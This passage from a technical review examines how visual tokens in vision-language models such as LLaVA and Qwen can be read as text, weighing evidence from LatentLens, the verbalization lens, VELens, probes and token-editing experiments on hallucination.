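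Krojer and colleagues found no systematic evidence that a few unusually large dimensions dominated the cosines. That doesn't rule out a common component spread over many dimensions. Subtracting each layer's average text vector before the comparison would be a better test. Such a component could explain why one layer gives the highest cosines, but not why the matching words fit the image.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that visual tokens skipped the early layers. The average benchmark score was 52.7 with the normal design, 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5, and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, so visual tokens seem to need little processing in the first few layers. Because the connector could adapt during retraining, the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary connector's outputs resemble middle-layer representations of text.

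The same paper also reports an experiment that made the visual token vectors of a trained model 100 times shorter. The early layers then changed these tokens about as much as they change text tokens, and the model became worse at understanding images. This fits the idea that the vectors' length normally protects visual tokens from harmful changes in the early layers. But the model was never trained on such short vectors, which may be a simpler explanation for the damage.

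Length might also explain an odd result from training the OLMo and CLIP connector. After 1,000 of 12,000 steps, 67% of visual tokens were interpretable in layers 0 and 1 but only 17% in the later layers. By step 6,000, about 75% were interpretable in both groups of layers. Shukor and Cord found that visual tokens grew longer as their connectors trained. If that happened here, the tokens at step 1,000 may have been short enough for the layers to change their direction.

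### How much the judge accepts

A single acceptable word out of five is a low bar. If GPT-5 accepted each word independently with probability p, the share of interpretable tokens would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵

If the five words for a token passed or failed independently, an acceptance rate of 10% per word would give 41%, and one of about 20% would give 68%. The five words are often similar and tend to pass or fail together, so the real rate is probably higher than 20%. Still, 68% doesn't mean that 68% of the returned words describe the image.

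Some of the accepted words would fit many photographs. The most frequent concrete words were "black", "white", "gray" and "brown", and the most frequent abstract ones were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop". Concrete words made up roughly 65% to 75% of the accepted matches. If the judge had accepted only concrete words, the share of tokens with an accepted match might have been closer to half, and some of those words could still have described one of the eight neighbouring patches.

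Stricter tests give much lower numbers. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* counted how often the embedding lens returned an object's annotated label for tokens inside that object's box. The lens did so for about 2% of tokens at the input and about 10% after layer 7. Neo and colleagues also required an exact word and reported 23.7% for LLaVA-1.5. Exact matching misses some good descriptions, so the true share of tokens with a specific, correct description probably lies between these numbers and those from looser tests.

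Krojer and colleagues don't report a control with random vectors, or with words taken from the wrong image. Without one, it is unclear how many tokens would pass by chance. Two of their other results give a rough idea for OLMo and CLIP:

- After only 100 training steps, when the connector had learned very little, 11.7% of tokens were interpretable.
- With the connector trained only to answer "top" or "bottom", 38.1% were interpretable.

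A token that conveys little about its patch can evidently score anywhere in this range, depending on which words it lies near. The normal connector's 72.3% is well above that range, so chance is unlikely to explain the main result. The 33% to 35% for the two larger models is harder to interpret, as are the overall averages for the embedding lens and the logit lens.

### Effects of the caption corpus

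LatentLens has an advantage over the other lenses because its captions come from Visual Genome, which describes everyday scenes, so nearly everything it can return is a word someone might use about a photograph. The embedding lens and the logit lens can return anything in the vocabulary, including punctuation, fragments and programming terms. For a patch where LatentLens found "a woman in a tan blazer", the embedding lens returned "o", "k" and "Drawable". LatentLens also completes fragments, turning "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry", while GPT-5 received the other lenses' fragments unchanged.

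One could separate this advantage from the effect of context by limiting the embedding lens to words in the captions and completing its fragments in the same way. If the embedding lens's score then rose to nearly 68%, the choice of words would matter more than the contextual vectors.

The researchers did test the size of the collection, using three of the pairs and four layers:

| Share of text vectors kept | Interpretable visual tokens |
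|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

They conclude that a small collection mainly makes the descriptions less precise. The score also depends little on precision, since well over half of the tokens still passed with 0.1% of the vectors. That leaves only a few thousand vectors, too few to cover most specific objects.

The top-ranked word can also depend on which captions are available. For 20 visual tokens, the researchers had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite the best captions to bring them closer to the token. This raised the highest cosine similarity in 17 cases, for example from 0.415 for "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" to 0.463 for "grand arched beige building". In seven cases, a different word became the best match. A caption returned by LatentLens is therefore the best available approximation, and may include details that are not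 in the visual token.

### A second method for the larger models

The low scores for larger models could mean that their visual tokens are less like text, or that LatentLens works less well on them. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, which Krojer co-wrote, tested this with a different lens. Its authors first looked for attention heads that help a model transcribe a printed word. They took the top 10% and added up the products of these heads' output and value matrices, which transform whatever the heads attend to:

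L = Σ W_O · W_V

The *verbalization lens* multiplies a visual token's state by L and then applies the logit lens. This estimates which words these heads would produce if they all attended to that token. Although the authors selected the heads using printed words, the lens also works on other patches. For example, when they forced the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model produced "feathers".

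On 100 images judged by the same GPT-5 criterion, the verbalization lens scored 40.5 percentage points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, averaged over six layers. Its scores stayed high across the layers, while those of LatentLens dropped in the early and middle layers. The low LatentLens score for this model therefore seems to reflect a weakness of LatentLens itself, and the same may be true for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

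On the other three models, Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-7B, the two lenses did about equally well. This partly answers the objection about the captions, because the verbalization lens chooses from the whole vocabulary. But training on images had changed all four models and may have changed these heads too, so the result may not extend to a frozen language model.

### Images optimised to match a word

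LatentLens starts from an image and looks for matching text. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, worked in the opposite direction. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at some layer of Gemma 3 4B and created an image to match it. Starting from plain grey, they adjusted the pixels over 600 steps to maximise

cos( Σᵢ αᵢ (pᵢ − b_image), w − b_text )

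where pᵢ are the visual tokens' states at that layer and w is the word's state. The baseline b_image is the average token of a grey image, and b_text is the average state of 100 other words. Subtracting them removes much of what all visual tokens or all words have in common. The weights αᵢ favour tokens that already resemble the word and, at first, those near the centre.

Optimisation like this can produce meaningless patterns that suit only one model. To make this less likely, the researchers built the image from coarse and fine components and repeatedly shifted it and added noise. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, what the image showed. If GPT-5 names the right animal, the word's vector must have led the optimisation to real visual features of that animal.

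When the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and 70% of the seasons at layer 1. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. The result for seasons is unimpressive because the question left only four possible answers. When the question didn't name the category, GPT-5 did reliably well only on animals, recognising about 45% at layers 1 and 5. The test included only ten animals, so this is good evidence that some words match visual features very early, but a poor estimate of how many do.

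Some of the images contained the written word instead of a picture of the object. Wybitul and colleagues didn't count how many. These images show that the model connects printed words with their text vectors, not that it connects the text with what the object looks like.

Recognition nearly vanished at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma, then partly recovered. The drop doesn't prove that images and text are unrelated in those layers, because the optimisation could have failed for other reasons. The researchers found no such drop when they made images of animals with InternVL3-8B.

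The method also shows only that some image matches the word, and ordinary photographs of a giraffe might not match it. Wybitul and colleagues checked real photographs for two words, "apple" and "orange", using 100 images of each fruit. In Gemma's early and late layers, each word was closer to images of its own fruit than to images of the other fruit. But around layers 15 to 22, both words were closer to random noise than to either fruit.

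Unlike Krojer and colleagues, they compared image and text representations from the same layer. Their result is compatible with the Mid-Layer Leap, because a visual token can resemble early-layer text in some respects and still be closer to text from the middle layers. It also challenges the claim, based on sparse autoencoders, that visual tokens match text features only in late layers. But that claim came from a frozen Gemma 2, whereas Gemma 3's developers trained the language model on images.

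### Reconciling LatentLens with the GPT-J result

Schwettmann and colleagues found that the words nearest to LiMBeR's visual tokens described the image no better than the words nearest to random vectors. This seems to contradict Krojer and colleagues, but the two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | GPT-J test | LatentLens test |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-J | 15 models, not including GPT-J |
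| Vision encoder | BEIT | CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and others |
| Text vectors | input embeddings | states of caption words at eight layers |
| Standard for the words | fit with the whole image or its captions | fit with the patch, its neighbours or the rest of the image |
| Criterion | better than random vectors on average | at least one acceptable word in five |

The choice of text vectors alone could explain the conflict. In the Qwen2 pairs, fewer than 20% of tokens were interpretable with the embedding lens, but 74.3% were interpretable with LatentLens in the pair with SigLIP. If GPT-J resembles Qwen2 in this respect, LiMBeR's tokens could be far from every useful input embedding and still be close to the vectors of words in context.

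The choice of criterion must also affect the results. An image patch of snow whose nearest words include "white" would pass Krojer and colleagues' test but add little to a score for the whole picture. Their judge might well also have accepted some of the words nearest to the random vectors used as the baseline in the GPT-J study.

Some of the other differences are less likely to be responsible. LiMBeR used a single matrix and short captions, but neither choice made much difference with OLMo and CLIP. BEIT was trained without text, but so was DINOv2. BEIT may still be part of the reason, because LiMBeR with BEIT conveyed the names of objects poorly. The choice of language model probably matters too, since even the embedding lens worked fairly well with OLMo. The lens's matches were often weak, though. In early tests with OLMo and CLIP, Krojer and colleagues found cosine similarities of about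 0.07 to 0.15, and the lowest were no better than those for a random vector.

The most direct way to settle the question would be to apply LatentLens to LiMBeR's visual tokens and to random vectors of the same length, and have the same judge score both. Until someone does this, the GPT-J result is best understood as a finding about input embeddings, and it doesn't show that visual tokens are unlike text in general.

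LatentLens also changes how we might interpret the neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues found. They concluded that the translation into language happens inside GPT-J. If LiMBeR's tokens already resemble words in context, its matrix does part of the translation. GPT-J would still have to do the rest, because the hidden state of "horse" in the middle of a caption is not yet a prediction of the word "horse". Neurons like the horse neuron could do this later step.

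### Whether the readings affect the output

Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether the model uses the information LatentLens identifies. In an early experiment, they zeroed up to 30% of the visual tokens, either those most similar to text or those least similar, to find out which mattered more for captions. Some of the language models behaved strangely, and the researchers left out the results because they were too preliminary.

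There is better evidence for the verbalization lens. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* used an approximate inverse of L to find a direction for each word in the visual tokens' states. Its authors then removed one word's direction from the tokens and added another's:

h′ = h − λ · v_old + αλ · v_new

Here λ measures how much of the old direction the token contains, so the edit hardly changes tokens that have none of it. With α = 4, replacing "ant" with "iPod" made Qwen3-VL-2B describe a photograph of an ant as a reddish-brown iPod resting on a plant stem. In a test on 256 images, these edits worked better than edits that used the words' output vectors directly.

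Qwen3-VL's descriptions thus depend on directions that the verbalization lens can decode. The experiment didn't use LatentLens, whose nearest captions might reflect a part of the visual token that the model doesn't use. To test that, one could move a visual token towards the contextual vectors of a different word and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

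## Image evidence that a model encodes but does not use

If a model calls a red traffic light green, its visual tokens may lack the colour, or they may contain it while the rest of the model fails to use it. The first kind of error calls for a better vision encoder or connector, and the second for changes to how the language model retrieves information from the tokens. Veikherman and colleagues tried to measure how common the second kind is.

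The experiment used 6,074 photographs in which people had marked objects and labelled their attributes. For each question, LLaVA-1.6-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to choose the colour, material or shape of one object from a list of possible answers (11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes). LLaVA answered 39.2% of the questions wrongly.

### Ranking the right word against its rivals

Their method, VELens (Visual Evidence Lens), tests whether the right answer is readable at the visual tokens that cover the object:

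1. Apply the logit lens to each of these tokens at every layer and rank the whole vocabulary.
2. Calculate the share of rival answers that rank below the right one.
3. Average this share over the tokens, which gives one number per layer.
4. Feed the numbers from all layers to a small classifier, which decides whether the evidence is present.

Suppose the object is a yellow car and the other possible answers are red, blue and green. The table gives invented ranks for three of the car's tokens at one layer.

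| Token on | yellow | red | blue | green | Score for "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bonnet | 40 | 12 | 300 | 2,100 | 2/3 |
| door | 9 | 55 | 80 | 400 | 1 |
| windscreen | 900 | 350 | 200 | 1,500 | 1/3 |

On the bonnet, "yellow" ranks above blue and green but below red, so it scores 2/3. The average for the layer is also 2/3. Neo and colleagues' exact-match test would require "yellow" to be the top word in the vocabulary, but this score does not.

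The real scores use four written forms of each word, such as "yellow" and "Yellow", and compare the best form of the tested answer with every form of the others. If all the forms were ranked at random, the score would average 0.8. This baseline does little harm, because the classifier learns which scores count as high by training on examples of both present and absent attributes.

Veikherman and colleagues evaluated the classifier by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to an attribute the object has than to one it lacks. In LLaVA, the AUC was 0.97 for colour and material and 0.91 for shape. In Qwen, it was 0.94 for colour and material and 0.87 for shape. Shape may be harder because a patch from the middle of a table can reveal its colour but not its outline.

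A second classifier tests whether the model has located the object, and an error counts as unused evidence only if both classifiers are positive. The best version used attention from the object's name in the question to the object's tokens. It reached an AUC of 1.00 in LLaVA and 0.96 in Qwen, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for a version based on word ranks. But this attention shows that the model found the right place, which is already a step towards using the evidence.

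The evidence appeared at different depths. In Qwen, the object's material was readable in the early layers, while evidence for its colour and for the object itself rose sharply near the final layer. In one LLaVA example, "hat" and "bowl" ranked first in the earliest layers, although most logit lens studies found fitting words only in later layers.

### Bounds on the rate of unused evidence

The classifiers found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a classifier can be wrong in both directions, Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds on the true rate. They made two altered copies of each image, one with noise added to the object and one with its surroundings blurred to make it stand out. With all rates taken over the model's errors, the bounds are

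lower bound = 1 − (share with no evidence found, original) / (share with no evidence found, noisy)

upper bound = (share with evidence found, original) / (share with evidence found, blurred surroundings)

Suppose the classifiers find no evidence in 16 of 100 errors, and in 69 of the same 100 after noise is added to the images. The argument assumes that when an error truly lacks evidence, the classifiers find none at least as often as they do with the noisy images, so at least 69% of the time. If N errors truly lack evidence, 0.69N can't exceed 16, so N is at most 23. The model must then have encoded evidence in at least 77 of the 100 errors.

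These round numbers are close to those for LLaVA, which had a lower bound of 77.5%. Qwen's lower bound was 61.0%. Blurring the surroundings hardly improved detection, so the upper bounds provide little information.

Nobody can check the assumption directly or observe which errors lack evidence. The assumption could fail if the classifiers rely on indirect cues. For example, the tokens on a tyre might favour "rubber" over "glass" because "tyre" and "rubber" often appear together in text, even if the tokens encode no information about the material. Noise makes the tyre harder to recognise, which weakens this cue. The classifiers would then return "no evidence" more often for noisy images than for clear images that lack the evidence, and the lower bound would be too high.

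Scoring the model's wrong answer as well would help. If the classifier often accepts both "red" and "green" for the same traffic light, finding "red" is weak evidence that the model encodes the light's color.

### Raising attention to the object

If the model encodes the evidence but fails to retrieve it, directing more attention to the object should correct some answers. Veikherman and colleagues added 2 to the attention scores from the question's words to the object's tokens in every head and layer, which multiplies the attention weights by about 7.4 before softmax normalizes them. This change corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

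The difference supports the diagnosis, since the classifiers separate errors that are easier to correct from harder ones. But three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained. More attention may be the wrong remedy, or the evidence may not be in a form that the model can use. Some corrections could also be luck, because a model that switches to another of five shapes has a fair chance of picking the right one.

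The intervention requires the object's location. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) instead uses the model's own attention to find the relevant region. It reports that deeper layers often attend to this region even when the answer is wrong, and that masking the image to highlight it improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models.

### Whether the model could use what a classifier extracts

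VELens combines scores from all layers and reads only the tokens inside a box that a person drew. The language model has to find the object itself and process the tokens through its layers in order, with fixed weights. Evidence that is enough for the classifier may therefore not be enough for the model.

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about where one object is relative to another. They trained linear probes on the model's states at the position where it chooses its answer. They also measured the model's own accuracy, for which chance is 50%, with the real image and with a plain grey one.

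| Question | Probe | Model, real image | Model, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe did best on "above or below", where the image made almost no difference to the model's answers. Amplifying the matching signal inside the model raised its accuracy from 59% to 79%, but accuracy rose by almost as much with the grey image, so the gain is weak evidence of unused visual knowledge. Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe and the amplification both depended on the model's preference for "above".

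This explanation is incomplete for the probe. A fixed preference for "above" can't indicate which answer is right, so the probe must have used something that varied between questions. That could be their wording (a lamp is usually above a table) or the image. Testing the probe on grey images would show which it was. Wording can't affect VELens's attribute scores, because the visual tokens come before the question, but cues within the image still could.

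The model's answers about depth were worse with the image than without it. The model apparently used real visual evidence, but incorrectly, so neither missing nor unused evidence explains the error.

The logit lens can also suggest knowledge that a model doesn't have. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) applied it at the last text position to wrong answers on POPE, a yes/no test of whether an object is present. The right answer ranked first in at least one middle layer for 74.5% of errors in LLaVA-1.5, 91.0% in Qwen2.5-VL and 68.5% in InternVL3. But the right answer appeared in the middle layers in 95% to 100% of errors where it was "yes" and in fewer than 5% where it was "no". Much of this apparent knowledge could therefore be a general tendency towards "yes" in those layers.

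Genpei Zhang also copied states from correctly answered questions into the failed runs. At any one layer and position, this corrected none of 50 answers in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer doesn't affect the output. But the copied states could hardly have corrected the answers even if the model did use them, because they came from questions with the opposite right answer. If the right answer is "yes" and the model says "no", the copied state encodes "no" and should leave the mistake in place.

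*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) provides a better test. Models were shown two images and asked which of four candidates in the second matched a marked spot in the first. With drawn squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time, while a probe on the answer position reached 64%. A readout given the locations of the marked shapes reached 100%, and it was almost perfect even on the vision encoder's output, because the matching shapes had identical pixels. Giving a readout the location can thus make a task trivial even when it is hard for the model, and VELens has a similar advantage.

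Zhaoning Zhang then removed or amplified the directions that the answer-position probe had used. The model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so this copy of the answer seems to have no effect on the output. The evidence is weaker for squiggles, because even a deliberate push towards another letter changed the answer in only 3% to 4% of questions. Such a push changed the answer in 10% to 19% of cases when the model matched points between photographs of the same scene, but editing the probe's directions still had no effect. The model answered most of these photograph questions correctly, so it must have used some other representation of the answer.

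### Small changes that make evidence usable

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared models' answers with direct readouts of their vision encoders on six tasks such as judging depth and matching points. The models did far worse than their own encoders, often near chance. The researchers tested three explanations:

- *The language model loses the visual information.* Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the vision encoder, which counts against this.
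- *The prompt is poor.* Training 1, 5 or 10 prefix vectors, much like the soft prompts described earlier, helped only a little.
- *The language model doesn't use the information well.* Fine-tuning it helped more than fine-tuning the vision encoder or the connector.

*Hidden in plain sight* concludes that the language model is the bottleneck. This is plausible, but the language model is also the largest component, so fine-tuning it leaves the most room to learn the task from scratch. The first finding also may not hold for every kind of information. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information for outlining objects built up through the first two thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply.

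Zhaoning Zhang shows that a small change to a model's weights can be enough for it to use more of the information in its visual tokens. One task was to match corresponding points on different objects of the same kind, such as the left ears of two dogs. Qwen3-VL-8B's visual tokens contained information about the match that didn't reach the answer position. Training only the queries and keys of 32 attention heads, about 0.02% of the model's weights, raised accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. The visual tokens evidently contained much of what the task required, but with its original weights the model compared them poorly.

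The choice of heads mattered less than this suggests. Zhang selected the 32 heads because they compare the two images, but training 32 random heads in the same layers reached 67.7%.

Another proposed explanation is that models lack names for some of what they encode. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models match nameable shapes better than unnameable ones, although probes find enough information for both. Teaching models made-up names for new shapes narrowed the difference, which suggests that models compare labels and neglect visual detail. *Seen but Unsaid* also found that names help, but they raised the answer-position probe's accuracy about as much as the model's. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap between probe and model accuracy differed by only 1.8 points between squiggles and nameable shapes, so a missing name doesn't explain why the model fails to use what the probe finds.

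### Editing objects out of the visual tokens

Editing readable content tests more directly whether it affects the output. In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues tried to remove objects from the captions of LLaVA-1.5 and of InstructBLIP, which keeps its language model frozen. Their method, ProjectAway, takes the text vector t that an object's name has at one layer and changes every visual token k that points partly in the same direction:

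k′ = k − α · (k · t / ‖t‖²) · t, if k · t > 0

With k = (3, 1) and t = (1, 0), setting α to 1 gives (0, 1), which removes the object's direction exactly. The LLaVA edit used α = 3.5, which here gives (−7.5, 1), so it goes beyond deleting information and pushes the token strongly away from the word.

They applied it to objects the models had mentioned in captions of 5,000 COCO photographs. The table shows how often the objects disappeared from the captions.

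| Model | Layer edited | Hallucinated objects | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19 | 86.0% | 6.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 1 | 83.3% | 16.2% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because the visual tokens represent them more weakly. The low removal rates for real objects show that a model can name an object without the text direction that the edit targets. In LLaVA, information about the object may have reached the text before the edit at layer 19. That can't explain the result for InstructBLIP, which was edited at layer 1, so its visual tokens probably also represent real objects in other directions.

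Removing one hallucination often led to another. In LLaVA, an edit meant to remove all hallucinated objects at once eliminated 72.8% of them, but the total fell only from 4,372 to 3,348, which implies about 2,000 new ones. In the description of one photograph of a cat in a cluttered room, the edit removed two imaginary people but introduced several suitcases.

This experiment used human labels to identify the hallucinations. In a more practical version, the researchers removed any mentioned object whose highest logit lens probability across the visual tokens and layers was below a threshold. On 500 images, this reduced hallucinated objects by 23.8% in LLaVA and 25.7% in InstructBLIP, compared with a standard way of generating captions. Moving visual tokens away from text helped here because the edit targeted incorrect words, although Shukor and Cord's correlation between text-like visual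 tokens and fewer hallucinations might suggest that it would do harm.

### An absent lamp and a forced choice

A model can also use the same image evidence to answer one question but not another. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a July 2026 LessWrong post, describes a test of this in one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 39 main images and 13 kinds of object. The sample is too small to give reliable rates for other images or models.

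When asked whether a photograph contained a lamp, LLaVA answered "yes" every time, both for the 39 photographs without a lamp and for those with one. When asked which of two things was in the image, such as a lamp or a dog, with the options given in both orders, it chose correctly in 75 of 78 cases, or 77 if "Dalmatian" counts as "dog".

The author read the visual tokens with the Jacobian lens from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Lee and colleagues applied to GLM-5.2. Among 32,000 vocabulary entries, objects in the picture had a median rank of 16. Absent objects ranked 111th if the question named them and 430th if it didn't. The question came before the image, so its words could influence the visual tokens, which probably explains why the named absent objects ranked higher. The ordinary logit lens separated present from absent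 objects in the same way, so the finding doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens.

The post attributes the hallucinated lamps to a bias towards "yes" that outweighs the visual evidence. The forced-choice result supports this, but choosing between a lamp and a dog is an easier task because it only requires comparing the evidence for each, while a yes/no question requires a threshold for how much evidence is enough. The constant "yes" is also unusual. LLaVA-1.5 scores about 86% on POPE, where always answering "yes" would score about 50%, so the order or wording of the question may have made the bias worse.

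The author also edited the model's states by swapping their components along two words' Jacobian directions. After swapping "dog" and "cat", LLaVA described a Dalmatian on a lawn as a "cat with black and white spots standing on grass". Swapping "car" and "plane" added a sky that wasn't in the photograph. An exact swap left neither word clearly favored, and the model switched fully only at 1.25 to 1.5 times that strength. Swapping two words unrelated to the image had no effect at the same strength. The directions therefore influence the description, but the edits covered the prompt text as well as the visual tokens, so the change may not have come from the visual tokens alone.
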